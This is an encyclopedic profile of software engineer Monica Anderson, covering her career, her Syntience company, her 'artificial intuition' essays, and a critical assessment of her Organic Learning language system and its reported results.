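# Monica Anderson: software engineer, founder of Syntience and advocate of artificial intuition

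## From industrial software to an independent research company

Monica Anderson is a Swedish-born software engineer in Silicon Valley and the founder of Syntience Inc., a small company that researches machine understanding of language. For more than twenty years she built traditional commercial artificial intelligence, in which programmers write down what the machine should know. On 1 January 2001 she also began working independently on programs that would learn a language from plain text, without starting from a programmer's description of it. She named this approach artificial intuition. For years she continued her paid work alongside this research, and much of the paid work remained conventional.

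Most of the record comes from Anderson's own profiles and biographies. Trade press and patent records give outside evidence for parts of it.

### Employment

In *Monica Anderson Biography*, Anderson says she has a master's degree in computer science, with a minor in electrical engineering, from Linköping University in Sweden, and that she taught college-level AI while still an undergraduate. She does not say when she received the degree.

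Anderson's earliest job with a known date was at Cisco, the network equipment maker, where she worked until 1994, according to a speaker biography on the podcast host Podbean. Her starting date is unknown. She writes in her Stack Overflow profile that she built three expert systems for Cisco to verify product configurations. An expert system applies rules that programmers have gathered from human specialists and written as code. A configuration checker uses rules about which parts fit together, so it can reject, for example, an order for a card that the chosen chassis cannot hold.

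After Cisco, Anderson worked in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human languages and covers search, document classification, translation and spam filtering. She lists Kanisa, Google, Kosmix and Sensai as her employers in this field. She also designed and implemented programming languages for Kanisa, Sensai and Dialogic Systems. According to the Podbean biography, she worked at Google until 2006. It is unclear when she started there, or when she worked for Kanisa, Kosmix or Dialogic Systems. If her list is chronological, which is a guess, she was at Kanisa before Google and at Kosmix sometime between 2006 and 2013.

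Sensai is much better documented, because it was a start-up that talked to the press as it looked for customers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sensai launches new platform that lets companies leverage their unstructured data* (2015), the idea was Anderson's. She thought companies would never find enough data scientists to work through their reports, emails and call transcripts, and that she could design a tool for any technically minded employee. She took the idea to Jonas Lamis, who became chief executive. Anderson became chief technology officer, and Michael P. Gusek was the third founder.

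The tool was a small programming language, Content Discovery Language, which the company pronounced "Cuddle". It was a data flow language, in which the user strings together ready-made operations and text passes from one to the next. In April 2015 it had about 40 operations, including some for cleaning data, grouping similar items and drawing charts, according to BigDATAwire's *Text Analytics Firm Gets Seed Money to Build ‘Cuddle’* (2015). The auditors of the industrial group Siemens used the system on a library of more than 1.4 million documents. WorldQuant, a hedge fund, ran it over about 80 sources to look for trading signals, and the Swiss bank UBS was another early customer. Sensai had seven employees at the time and had just raised $900,000 from investors including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

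The sources disagree about when Sensai began. Anderson writes that she had been its chief technology officer since 2013, and SiliconANGLE reported in March 2015 that the company was two years old. FinSMEs (2015), a funding news site, put the founding in 2014 and named only Lamis as founder. The 2013 date has better support, and 2014 may be the year of a formal step such as incorporation. Anderson omits Sensai from her later biography. She had probably left the company by the time she wrote it, but the date she left cannot be established.

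Cuddle belonged to the conventional side of her career. People chose its operations and programmed them, and an analyst then decided how to combine them. Lamis told BigDATAwire that nobody was asking for more advanced algorithms yet, and that he expected to introduce deep learning in 2016 and 2017. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers. A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. It learns from examples by adjusting those strengths, whereas an expert system needs a person to write new rules. By then Anderson had spent at least twelve years on her own learning system, but the product she designed for Sensai went to market with hand-built parts.

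### The founding of Syntience

Anderson dates the start of that research to 1 January 2001. The IT History Society, which keeps a catalogue of computing companies, dates the first experiments to January 2001 and the formation of Syntience to 13 April 2004. The company evidently supplied the entry, which refers readers to "our links page", so it offers little independent confirmation. Syntience's own website also gives 2004 as the year the company was formed.

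By these dates, Anderson formed Syntience about two years before she left Google. She says her Google income and stock options helped pay for the research. She kept running the company after she took the post at Sensai, and BigDATAwire still described her as Syntience's chief executive in April 2015.

The stated goal was an algorithm that could learn any human language from plain text, with nobody labelling or correcting the examples. According to the IT History Society's entry, the company planned to finish the algorithm and license it to businesses that needed software to understand language. Expected uses included legal discovery (searching documents for evidence in a lawsuit), spam and hate-speech filters, machine translation, summarisation, and research assistants that could read large numbers of reports. Licensees would receive the algorithm in a form they could not reverse engineer.

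Secrecy was therefore part of the plan. Anderson discusses the principles in public and protects the details as trade secrets. Unlike a patent, a trade secret never expires and requires no published description. But it gives its owner no claim against somebody who arrives at the same method independently, and it prevents outsiders from examining the method. Syntience now offers a free test version of its software as an online server, so people can send in text and see results without receiving the learning program. Anderson names no paying licensee in her biography, and Syntience names none on its website.

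Syntience had little money for wages, and Anderson writes that "a handful of co-researchers" worked for equity. She describes the current design as entirely hers and says that she owns all the intellectual property. BigDATAwire reported that Gusek had worked with Anderson at Syntience, but it is unknown whether he worked for equity.

Anderson and the company now cite the early start when presenting the work. The IT History Society's entry describes her as a pioneer of deep neural networks because deep learning became widely known only in 2012. Other researchers had been training networks of several layers since the 1980s, so her 2001 start came before the boom but late in the field's history.

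In her biography she goes further, claiming 23 years of research on large language models and adding that fewer than ten people could say the same. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, is a large neural network that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, and can write by doing this repeatedly. Anderson stretches the term to cover her own system, which uses a different design. When she wrote the biography, her system could classify text but not hold a conversation, and she was still adapting it to predict text. The 23 years are better read as time spent on machines that learn language, which her other profiles support.

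### Funding

*Monica Anderson Biography* is undated. It counts 23 years from 2001, which suggests 2024, and Anderson mentions that her profile picture comes from a dinner in June of that year, so she wrote or revised the text in mid-2024 or later. Her account of the company's finances dates from about then, and Syntience may have found new backing since.

In it she calls the research "entirely self funded" and lists the sources as Google income and stock options, a few short spells of employment, and consulting. This is hard to reconcile with her later statement that she has recently lost her "main patron", who had been with her for more than five years. The patron's support would therefore have begun in 2019 or earlier. She names neither the patron nor a sum. Both statements could be true if the patron was in effect a consulting client, or if by "self funded" she means only that no investor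 bought into the company. In the ordinary sense of her words, somebody else paid for part of the work from the late 2010s onward. Syntience's description of itself as "independent and privately funded" would fit either reading.

Anderson's account suggests that venture capital played no part. She pitched to Andreessen Horowitz in 2017, two years after the firm had appeared among Sensai's backers, and had pitched to nobody since. She does not report the firm's answer, though "entirely self funded" implies that no investment followed. She was waiting because she believed she was close to making the system generate language, and she estimated that the company would be worth a thousand times more once she could demonstrate this.

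She also thought the market had become less favorable to her. She believed that software that learns only the syntax of a language is enough for filtering and sorting messages and would still have buyers, but that the success of ChatGPT had "changed the funding landscape". With the patron gone, she offered interviews, corporate workshops and joint development deals, and said she would take a job with any employer who let her keep the rights to her present and future systems.

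The costs she describes are small by the standards of AI research. She worked with two Macs and two Linux machines, one of them with 1.5 terabytes of memory for her own algorithms, and kept three servers in the cloud. She used two television sets, which had cost $320 each, as monitors.

### Patents and publications

Patent Leaderboard, a website that ranks inventors, lists 28 United States patents on its page *Monica Anderson*, 26 under Google and two under Consona CRM, a business software company. The site places the inventor in Los Altos, California, where Syntience has its address, so she is unlikely to be a namesake. One of Anderson's speaker biographies credits her with only a "handful of patents".

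The two Consona patents, from 2008 and 2009, share the title *System and method for providing an intelligent multi-step dialog with a user*. In them, Fratkina, Anderson and colleagues describe a program that looks up information for a client through an exchange in several stages. It converts the request into a "dialog state", modifies that state and generates its response from it, until it has identified particular items in a map of the available knowledge. This work probably comes from Kanisa, where Anderson worked with both natural language and programming languages. The Consona name is consistent with that inference because patents change hands, and RPX's database entry for the same invention lists 26 assignments, or recorded transfers of patent rights.

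The Google patents available for closer inspection concern online chat. In an ordinary chat system, people enter a room devoted to one topic and see only what others post there. *Chat system without topic-specific rooms* (Anderson, 2011) removes the rooms. Each user writes a "focus specification", a list of the subjects, authors and news feeds that interest them. The server builds an index that links each term to the users who listed it, and checks each incoming message against the index to find its readers. Sliders control how many messages a user receives and what share of them are popular ones from outside their chosen subjects. Users can also select a message and follow the replies to it. *Graphical user interface for chat room with thin walls* (Anderson, 2011) keeps the rooms but also shows messages from nearby ones.

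She is the only inventor named on either patent, and Google owns both. The patents were filed on 21 and 22 March 2007, but according to the Podbean biography, she left Google in an earlier year. Most likely she had the ideas as an employee and the paperwork took longer, although the biography's date could also be slightly off.

Some of the 28 patents appear to cover the same invention. Google obtained three under the title *Voting in chat system without topic-specific rooms*, on applications from March 2007, December 2010 and September 2012. It also kept receiving patents in the series long after Anderson had left. Patent Leaderboard lists three grants for 2017, three for 2018 and two for 2019. One of the 2017 grants, on broadcasting messages, has the same title as an application from March 2007. In January 2022 Google received another, Anderson's *Systems and methods for relaying messages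 in a communications system* (2022), for a server that passes a user's comment on a message to everyone following that message or its author. The repeated titles and subjects suggest that Google was extending old filings.

None of the patents described here covers the language-learning algorithm, which is a trade secret. The interest in routing messages carried over to Syntience, which plans a message router named Bubble City.

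Anderson has no academic publications. In the biography, she gives as reasons that she has been outside academia since college and that she cannot post a paper even on arXiv, the public archive where most AI researchers put their work, unless two published authors vouch for her competence. The arXiv rule does not explain why she has no journal or conference papers, since many journals and conferences accept submissions from people without a university post. Her secrecy about the algorithm, which she does not mention as a reason, is another obstacle, because reviewers would want enough detail to judge the method. She publishes instead on her own websites, Substack and Facebook, and in about a dozen videos. She posts most of her material on Facebook first to get comments.

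## Artificial intuition and the essays that set it out

Anderson's websites and posts, which date back to 2007, develop a single argument. She holds that most of what people do in a day involves no logical deduction. People recognise faces, cross rooms and follow conversations without being able to list the steps afterwards. AI researchers nevertheless spent decades programming computers to deduce. She calls the missing ability artificial intuition, which a machine would learn from experience and use to make sense of things without relying on logic.

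### Understanding before reasoning

Anderson states the argument most briefly in her Stack Overflow profile, where she divides thinking into understanding and reasoning. She describes understanding as the base skill behind language, vision and movement control. It is subconscious and works on many things in parallel, so its results seem to arrive at once. Reasoning is slow and goes one step at a time, and people use it for planning and in "a few other classes of situations".

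Reasoning comes after understanding because logic needs concepts that it cannot supply. A program can easily work out that if all dogs bark and Rex is a dog, then Rex barks. It is much harder to recognize Rex as a dog in a photograph, or to tell from a sentence that a hot dog is not a dog. Anderson argues that these judgments require understanding, and that nobody can reason about what they do not yet understand. She adds that understanding also evolved before reasoning.

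She blames introspection for the early researchers' mistake. People can observe their own reasoning but not their own understanding, so the researchers took reasoning for the whole of intelligence. The history partly supports her. In the late 1950s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver, an early reasoning program, with the help of volunteers who talked aloud while they solved logic problems. But in the same years Oliver Selfridge described Pandemonium, a machine that learned to recognise patterns. Anderson calls Selfridge "the first AI Epistemologist" and named a computer after him.

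In the profile, Anderson also writes that understanding takes over 99.9% of "the brain's cycles". She gives no measurement or calculation for this figure, which is emphasis rather than a finding. She refers readers to Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), but that book is about judgment and choice, not how the brain divides its resources. A brain also has no clock cycles to count, unlike a computer's processor. The nearest measurable equivalent is probably energy, and hard mental work raises the brain's energy use by a few per cent at most. That fits the direction of her claim, but a few per cent is far more than the 0.1% her figure leaves for everything other than understanding. Much of the remaining activity regulates the body or has no known purpose, so it can't all be counted as understanding.

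Anderson concludes from all this that a machine must learn to understand before it can usefully reason. This applies to machines that have to deal with an untidy world without people organizing the facts for them, but it is too strong as a rule for every machine. The configuration checkers she built for Cisco reasoned usefully without understanding network equipment, because people who already understood the equipment had supplied tidy facts about it.

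### Who does the simplifying

Anderson uses the term epistemic reduction for discarding what is irrelevant in a messy situation until a usable concept or model is left. To find how long a dropped stone takes to reach the ground, a physicist ignores its colour and its owner and keeps only the height h and the strength of gravity g. The answer is then √(2h/g), which a pocket calculator can compute. In *Experimental Epistemology*, an undated introduction on Substack, Anderson argues that this reduction has to happen before science can start, because scientists must first decide which model to use. She thinks AI research should concentrate on getting machines to do this reduction by themselves.

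Spam filtering shows the difference between a person's reduction and a machine's. To build the older kind of filter, a programmer reads a few hundred unwanted messages, notices what they have in common and writes rules. The word "free" might add two points, a subject line in capitals another two, and the filter blocks anything that reaches five. The programmer has done the whole reduction, and the software only adds up points. When spammers start writing "fr3e", the filter misses the word until the programmer notices and adds a rule.

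A learning filter starts from examples, say 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and counts how many in each group contain each word. If "free" appears in 300 of the spam messages and 60 of the legitimate ones, it is five times as common in spam. If "meeting" appears in 10 spam messages and 200 legitimate ones, it is 20 times as common in legitimate mail. For a new message containing both words, the filter multiplies 5 by 1/20 and gets odds of one to four, or a 20% chance of spam. This calculation treats the words as independent and assumes that half of all mail is spam. The filter learns from the examples alone that "meeting" matters, and it will learn the same about "fr3e" once users have reported enough messages containing it.

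Even so, the programmer has done part of the reduction by deciding to consider only which words are present, not their order. A neural network that reads raw characters leaves more of the reduction to the machine, but somebody still had to sort the 2,000 examples into two groups.

Anderson calls a method model-free if the system itself creates all models of the "Problem Domain", the subject it deals with, according to the notes to a podcast interview, *Artificial Intuition* (2015). The name is confusing because such a system ends up full of models, though none come from a programmer. The term also has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards. There, a model-free method learns which actions lead to rewards without learning to predict how its surroundings will respond. A system that did learn those predictions could still be model-free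 in Anderson's sense.

Anderson also uses the terms reductionism and holism in her own way. By reductionism, philosophers usually mean explaining a whole through its parts. Anderson means solving a problem with an explicit simplified model, as the physicist does with the stone. Holism means solving it without such a model, as a child does when catching a ball. According to The Futurists' podcast episode *Holistic Principles and AI* (2023), she sorts all problem-solving methods into two categories, presumably these two, and separates complicated problems from complex ones. In the common version of that distinction, a jet engine is complicated because it has thousands of parts, but engineers can study them separately. An economy is complex because its parts keep reacting to one another, so simplified models of it soon go wrong. Anderson thinks scientists rely too heavily on reductionism, which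 would do the most harm with complex problems.

These definitions are not fully consistent. A filter that has learned which words matter has a simplified model of spam, much as the programmer had. It counts as holistic only because no person wrote the model down. The contrast makes the most sense if it is about who performs the reduction, and Anderson's later writing moves toward this view.

### From the 2007 blog to Substack

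Anderson dates artificial-intuition.com, the first of the sites, to 2007. As its name suggests, she was then contrasting intuition with logic, and Syntience explained its work in the same terms for some years. Andrea Kuszewski, a behaviour therapist who worked at the company as a "robopsychologist", wrote about the idea during this period. In *I, Robopsychologist, Part 2*, Kuszewski (2012) equated artificial intuition with what psychologists call System 1, or automatic and unconscious thinking. She compared specifying a robot's every movement to walking across a room while having to command each muscle and judge each shift of balance, which would exhaust anyone halfway.

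Kuszewski wrote that Anderson's program had no dictionary or built-in rules and worked out meaning from context, and that nobody had successfully built AI on this kind of thinking before. Kuszewski reported no test results and, as a member of staff, was not a neutral source. The claim to be first is also doubtful, because since about 1990 other researchers had been using a statistical technique called latent semantic analysis to find words with related meanings from the texts where they occur, without a dictionary.

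Her references include Anderson's essay "Reduction Considered Harmful" in *H+ Magazine*, so by early 2012 Anderson was criticizing reduction as well as logic. By 2015 the podcast notes used the terms "Model Free Methods", "Understanding Machines" and "Epistemological AI". The emphasis had moved from the kind of thinking Anderson wanted to imitate to who supplies the models.

In June 2017 she began publishing chapters on a new site. Ghost's *Experimental Epistemology* page lists the first three as "Why AI Works", "Our Greatest Invention" and "Two Dirty Words". The dirty words are most likely reductionism and holism. The first title shows how far her position had changed since 2007, when she was proposing an alternative to mainstream AI. By 2017 neural networks were the mainstream, and she was offering to explain their success.

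The site is named after experimental epistemology, a small branch of the philosophical study of knowledge. Anderson quotes the philosopher James Beebe's definition, in which experimental epistemologists use the methods of cognitive science, such as experiments on people, to inform philosophical debates about knowledge. In her version, the experiments run on computers. A researcher forms a theory of how learning or abstraction works, programs it and sees how well the program does. The theory has to be detailed enough to program, but it will not consist of equations, because she believes that science has none for learning, understanding, reasoning or creativity.

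Anderson marks "The Red Pill of Machine Learning", also on that site, as the most important item in her list of links. It adds the thesis that machine learning is not scientific, and it offers maxims from epistemology as hints for designers. One is that "you are known by the company you keep". She uses it to justify embeddings, the lists of numbers that neural networks use to represent words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. Another maxim is that all useful novelty comes from variation and selection, which she gives as the reason genetic algorithms work. These programs make random changes to candidate solutions and keep the best. Both maxims correspond to working techniques, but the techniques came first. The maxims would be more convincing as hints if they had led someone to a new technique.

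In the Substack newsletter *Zeroth Principles of AI*, Anderson extends the thesis to epistemology. An engineer who works from first principles starts with basic scientific laws. Anderson wants readers to start one level below that, with epistemology, where someone decides which laws are relevant. The posts of 2024 and 2025 apply this to topics such as ethics, creativity and problem solving. One is titled "AI Laughs At NP-Hardness" and subtitled "Intelligence is fortunately not Scientific". NP-hard problems, such as finding the shortest route through hundreds of cities, have no known fast method that always gives the exact answer. It is uncontroversial that a good guess is often enough in practice. This does not contradict the theory of NP-hardness, which concerns guaranteed answers.

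By this time she had also stopped contrasting logic with intuition and instead contrasted "20th Century AI" with "21st Century AI", which she calls "close to polar opposites". The newer labels cover the whole deep learning industry, whereas artificial intuition had been the name of one company's approach.

### Dreyfus and Kahneman

Others had drawn similar distinctions before her. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked rule-based, or symbolic, AI in a 1965 report and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that people cope with the world through skills and a sense of what matters, which no list of rules could capture. Anderson's case against early AI is similar, but Dreyfus thought that human understanding depends on having a body and needs, whereas Anderson expects a machine to learn a language from text alone. Dreyfus also held that beginners at a skill follow rules and that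 experts stop relying on them, which seems to reverse Anderson's order, in which understanding comes first. The two views can be reconciled, since a learner driver who follows the rule "change gear at 15 miles an hour" already understands what gears and speeds are.

Anderson herself points to Kahneman's distinction between fast and slow thinking, but much of Kahneman's work is about the errors that fast thinking causes. In one well-known problem, people read that Bill is intelligent, punctual, unimaginative and good at mathematics. They then judge whether he is more likely to play in a rock band or to be an accountant who plays in a rock band. Many choose the second, although it cannot be more likely, because anyone who fits it also fits the first. Anderson describes understanding as the real basis of intelligence, but in cases like Bill's, the quick impression needs correcting.

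The boundary may also be less sharp than either of them suggests. In 2011 Medical Xpress reported psychologist Wim De Neys's proposal that logical thinking may itself be partly intuitive. In De Neys's experiments, people who gave the stereotyped answer to such problems were less sure of it than of their answers to similar problems without a conflict. They had apparently registered the logic at some level before reasoning deliberately.

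### How well the argument has held up

Deep learning is the best evidence for Anderson's position. Since 2012, learned systems have displaced hand-built ones in speech recognition, translation and image recognition, and no team of programmers has written rules that perform nearly as well as language models. Chen, Grimm and colleagues write in their review article *Machine understanding* that image recognition systems appear to have some understanding of objects and scenes, and language models some understanding of language. Anderson argued for learned models over programmed ones before most of this happened. However, the evidence comes from other people's networks and supports only the general approach.

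It is less clear that any of these systems is model-free. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning cannot do without theory, because any formal method of learning from examples needs some concepts to get started. Engineers choose a network's architecture, training data and objective, and some of these choices reflect knowledge of the subject. For example, many image networks apply the same small detectors to every part of a picture because their designers know that the same object can appear anywhere in it.

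Anderson has a partial reply, since her definition rules out only models of the subject, and she wants programmers to supply a solid theory of learning. She also quotes with approval Patrick Winston of MIT, who said that people can learn only what they already almost know, so she is not claiming that learning starts from nothing. This reply covers general learning rules but not the cat detectors or the people who select the training text. Her strict "all" describes an ideal that systems approach to different degrees. The trend has been in her favour, as newer image networks have less knowledge of pictures built in and learn more from data.

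Anderson's claim that science has no equations for learning is wrong as stated. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant founded a mathematical theory of learning. One of its standard results concerns a learner that has N candidate rules, one of them correct, and picks any rule that fits all its examples. If it has seen at least (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε random examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its rule will be wrong on no more than a fraction ε of new cases. With a million candidates, about 1,700 examples give 95% confidence of an error rate below 1%. But the formula takes the list of candidates as given. Anderson's claim still holds for drawing up that list, which is the kind of work she means by epistemic reduction.

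Researchers inside the field have made a milder version of the complaint that machine learning is unscientific. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, writes that AI has advanced largely through "alchemical" experimentation, without the foundations of a mature discipline. Nguyen proposes a framework for making AI more rigorous, including scientific understanding of how the systems work, whereas Anderson thinks science is the wrong place to look for the answer.

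Current language models are harder to fit into her scheme, because they also reason at length. Developers first train them to predict text, then train many of them on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. These models learn to write out long chains of steps before they answer, and do much better as a result. The order of training matches Anderson's, and nobody programmed the logic by hand. But reasoning has turned out to matter far more than her "few other classes of situations" would suggest. The same network also handles both intuition and reasoning, since it writes a chain of reasoning one word at a time and each word is the kind of quick, learned guess that she would call intuition.

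People disagree about whether this resembles human intuition. Dan Shipper, chief executive of the media company Every, told Big Think that neural networks operate much like human intuition, which also comes from thousands of hours of experience. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Quanta Magazine in 2026 that AI systems learn and reason very differently from people. Anderson's core argument does not depend on the resemblance, because it requires only that a machine learn its own concepts, but Kuszewski's version does, because its program copies the way humans learn.

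Errors in learned judgment can also be hard to trace, a problem the essays' maxims don't address. Johanssen and Wang, in *Artificial Intuition in Tech Journalism on AI*, studied how technology journalists write about AI that acts intuitively, and found that the journalists paid too little attention to bias and to whether anyone can explain the system's decisions. Anderson's maxim that "all intelligences are fallible" allows for errors but doesn't help anyone find them. If a hand-written filter blocks a company's invoices, the programmer can look up the rule responsible, but in a neural network the cause may lie among millions of connection strengths.

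## Organic Learning, the language system built at Syntience

Organic Learning is the algorithm Anderson uses to try to put artificial intuition into practice. It takes plain text in any language and builds a network of nodes from it. A second program, Understanding Machine One (UM1), then uses the finished network to analyse new text. Anderson describes both programs in chapters 8 and 9 of her Experimental Epistemology site, but she keeps the working details secret, so outsiders know more about the system's parts and reported results than about how it learns.

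### How the network grows

The network starts empty, and the program adds nodes as needed while it processes a text. According to Syntience, each node is a separate object in the programming language Java. Anderson calls the nodes pseudo-neurons and the links between them pseudo-synapses. She describes their design as "trivial but epistemologically adequate", presumably meaning that they are very simple but can hold what the system needs to learn.

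Developers of a conventional language model fix its number of connections before training, often at many billions, and give them random strengths. The model guesses the next piece of a text, and backpropagation calculates how much each connection contributed to the error. Gradient descent then shifts every strength slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and training repeats these steps many times. This works only if a small change in a strength produces a small, calculable change in the output. A node in Organic Learning either exists or doesn't, which allows no such small change, so the system needs another way to decide what to keep.

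Anderson calls the other way Neural Darwinism. The neuroscientist Gerald Edelman coined the term in the 1980s for the theory that the brain produces varied groups of neurons and strengthens the ones that prove useful. On The Futurists' *Bioplausible Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Anderson also presented her design as a form of Darwinian selection. In her biography she does not explain what varies in Organic Learning or what determines which nodes survive.

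Byte-pair encoding, an older technique that developers use to prepare text for language models, gives some idea of how a program can build units out of characters without gradient descent. It repeatedly joins the two neighbouring symbols that occur together most often into a new unit. Given "low lower lowest", it can join "l" and "o", then "lo" and "w", to form "low" without being told that it is a word. Organic Learning may work quite differently, and Anderson intends its nodes to capture more than common spellings.

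Organic Learning reads one character at a time. Most language models read tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a list that developers compile before training. Organic Learning needs no such list, which suits Anderson's aim of supplying no model of the language and lets the same program start learning Finnish or Japanese.

Anderson says a graphics processor, or GPU, would not help her system. GPUs are fast because they carry out the same multiplication on thousands of numbers at once, but following links from node to node involves little multiplication. Her network is stored in a computer's main memory, and she expects her machine with 1.5 terabytes to hold far more language than a GPU with 80 gigabytes. That comparison somewhat overstates her system's advantage, because developers routinely spread a large model over many GPUs.

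Separate nodes might make mistakes easier to trace than in a conventional neural network. According to the company's entry at the IT History Society, the system would provide "semi-reified concepts", which would help engineers debug and patch it while it runs. If one node stood for invoices, for example, an engineer could look for the link that led a filter to treat them as spam. This is plausible for a small network, but the entry includes no example of such a repair.

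### Comparing texts by the nodes they reach

Anderson released a demonstration of UM1 in December 2020, according to *Researching LLMs since January 1, 2001*, which she posted on GitHub under the username pandemonica. It runs as a web service. A user's program sends in text, and UM1 returns the identifiers of the network nodes that the text reached. It does not return a label such as "spam" or "sport" when it receives only text, so the user needs a way to compare sets of identifiers.

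Anderson uses the Jaccard distance, which IBM's *What is Jaccard similarity?* defines as one minus the Jaccard similarity. For two sets A and B, the similarity is the number of items they share divided by the number of distinct items in both together:

distance = 1 − |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one message reaches nodes {3, 17, 42, 88} and another reaches {17, 42, 88, 105}. They share three of the five distinct nodes, so their similarity is 3/5 and their distance is 0.4. The distance is 0 when two messages reach exactly the same nodes and 1 when they share none. A simple classifier could give a new message the same label as the nearest example that a person has labelled.

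Anderson contrasts her measure with Euclidean distance, the straight-line distance between two points. Euclidean distance suits the embeddings in a language model, whose numbers work like coordinates. The points (0.2, 0.7) and (0.5, 0.3) differ by 0.3 and 0.4, so they lie √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 apart. Developers often compare the angle between embeddings instead, but either way the numbers are quantities, and a slightly different number means a slightly different position. UM1's identifiers are only names, so node 88 is no closer to node 89 than to node 3.

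This makes synonyms a problem. A language model gives "car" and "automobile" similar embeddings, but the Jaccard distance counts them as completely different if they lead to no shared node in Anderson's network. Anderson is working on what she calls Connectome Algorithms to discover synonyms, abstractions and other related items in the network. When she wrote her biography, in about 2024, they were "not quite working yet".

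Jaccard distance is a standard tool. The University of Utah lecture notes *Jaccard Similarity and k-Grams* apply it to the words in documents, for example to spot plagiarised homework without understanding the content. The same calculation works on k-grams, which are runs of k consecutive words or characters. Comparing how well UM1's identifiers and raw k-grams sort the same messages would therefore show how much the learned network adds to the classification.

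### Speed and test results

Syntience says that "under certain constraints" Organic Learning can learn a useful amount of any language in five minutes from a 5-megabyte text file. It does this on an old laptop without a GPU, and nobody labels or corrects anything. In English, 5 megabytes is about five million characters, or eight or nine novels. The same file would hold fewer characters in languages such as Russian, whose letters take more bytes to store. The company's summary does not define "a useful amount" or list the constraints.

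Anderson reports that after this training the system scores 100% on her own classification test in English. She describes the test as simple but fair. It is "non-adversarial", meaning it has no items meant to trick the system, and "out-of-corpus", meaning the test sentences do not come from the training text. A video in chapter 8 shows the system learning English on her laptop, with repeated tests along the way.

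A perfect score is stronger evidence when the test has more items. Anderson leaves the number of items and the scoring method to the code and data on GitHub. If a system gets all of 20 randomly chosen items right, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 items, the limit falls to 0.3%. The score would also be weaker evidence if Anderson used the same test to choose between versions of her system, because the chosen version would tend to do better on it than on fresh material. She said in March 2023 that she had written 23 learning programs since 2001 and that two of them worked, numbers 21 and 23, according to the podcast The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 086*. Number 23 produced the network in UM1.

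Fast learning is useful in this kind of work regardless of the final score, because Anderson can change the program and test the result within minutes. A team training a large model may wait weeks to find out whether a change helped.

UM1 is faster still once the network exists. Anderson puts its speed at almost one million characters a second on any reasonable machine, and half that on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer about the size of a credit card. At the higher speed, it could process some 3,500 messages of 280 characters every second, or about 300 million a day.

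All these figures concern classification. Anderson says the demonstration learned only syntax and cannot hold a dialogue. Linguists use "syntax" for the rules by which words combine into sentences. Anderson seems to use it more loosely, for the recurring forms of a language as opposed to their meaning, since she considers it sufficient for filtering spam and hate speech. Many unwanted messages can be recognized by their wording, but "I'd love to see you try that again" can be encouragement or a threat. The company also expected the system to learn something about the world, according to the company's IT History Society entry.

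### The energy estimate

Anderson estimates that her syntax learning needs about a millionth of the time and energy it takes to train a GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT, though she adds that this is "not a fair comparison". On The Futurists she claimed more broadly that one could build an AI that uses a million times less energy, and the episode's description does not limit the claim to syntax. An earlier, undated project page on Intel DevMesh, *Organic Learning*, gives a much smaller figure, describing the algorithm as learning languages 100 to 1,000 times faster than deep learning and about as well.

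She does not show how she arrived at a millionth, but energy use allows a rough check. David Patterson and colleagues at Google estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took about 1,287 megawatt-hours. A laptop that draws 60 watts for five minutes uses 5 watt-hours, or about one 250-millionth as much, so Anderson's figure is cautious as far as energy goes.

Most of the saving, however, comes from training on less text. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 1.2 trillion characters, 240,000 times as much as Anderson's 5 megabytes. Per character, the laptop's advantage is about a thousandfold, close to the top of the range on Intel DevMesh. GPT-3 could also do more once trained, including writing articles, translating and answering questions.

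The claim about time also needs qualifying. A million times five minutes is nine and a half years, and nobody trains a model for that long, so the figure makes sense only as the combined hours of all the processors working in parallel.

A small text classifier would be a better comparison than a GPT. In 2016 Armand Joulin and colleagues at Facebook reported that fastText could train on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on ordinary CPUs. That is over a thousand times as much text as Organic Learning uses, in about twice the time. FastText learned to classify from labelled examples and probably ran on a faster machine than an old laptop, but fast text classification on ordinary hardware did exist before UM1. Anderson's stronger selling point is that her system needs no labels to learn a language, and a test against other methods that learn from unlabelled text would show how valuable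 that is.

Outsiders could run part of such a test with the free version of UM1, for which Syntience provides test code in Python. They could send it a public collection of labelled messages and see how well the identifiers separate them. But the learning program is secret, so other researchers cannot repeat the five-minute run, try a different text or language, or measure the energy used. They also cannot check Anderson's main claim about the program, that it contains no hand-made knowledge of language.

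### Generating text

Anderson has been trying for some years to extend her system from sorting text to writing it. In the March 2023 interview, she said she was working on ChatGPT-like conversations. In her biography, written a year or more later, she said she had adapted GPT-style next-token prediction to her system and was programming it, but had "no publishable results yet".

Prediction is a natural next step, because a network that has stored which characters and words follow one another already holds some of the necessary information. Predicting well is much harder. Continuing "She put the ice in the oven and an hour later it was" requires knowing what ovens do to ice, which goes beyond syntax. Anderson agrees that AI needs both syntax and semantics. In her scheme, syntax comes first and the Connectome Algorithms are meant to supply much of the semantics, so progress on generation probably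 depends on getting those algorithms to work.

Syntience's long-term goal is a portable personal AI that listens and speaks, like the one in the film *Her*. A system that learns and runs on a laptop would suit a portable device, but the AI would also need to recognise speech and keep track of a conversation, and UM1 does neither.

### Bubble City

The company's nearer goal is Bubble City, a message service that would use UM1. Syntience calls it an "Idea Router". It grew out of the chat systems that Anderson patented for Google. She published a design for it in October 2022 as an alternative to Twitter, and explained it at length on The Jim Rutt Show.

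Anderson thinks people on Twitter follow other people only as a substitute for following subjects, which computers could not recognise well enough. A Bubble City user types in a subject and gets a "bubble", a filter that admits messages about it. Somebody in New York who wants a lift to a conference in Boston would enter the conference's name and "carpool" and see messages from everyone with the same interest, including some from days earlier. The filter would recognise and keep out a sales pitch for sunglasses aimed at the conference-goers. Nobody could send a message to a particular user, so users would have no unwanted messages to block.

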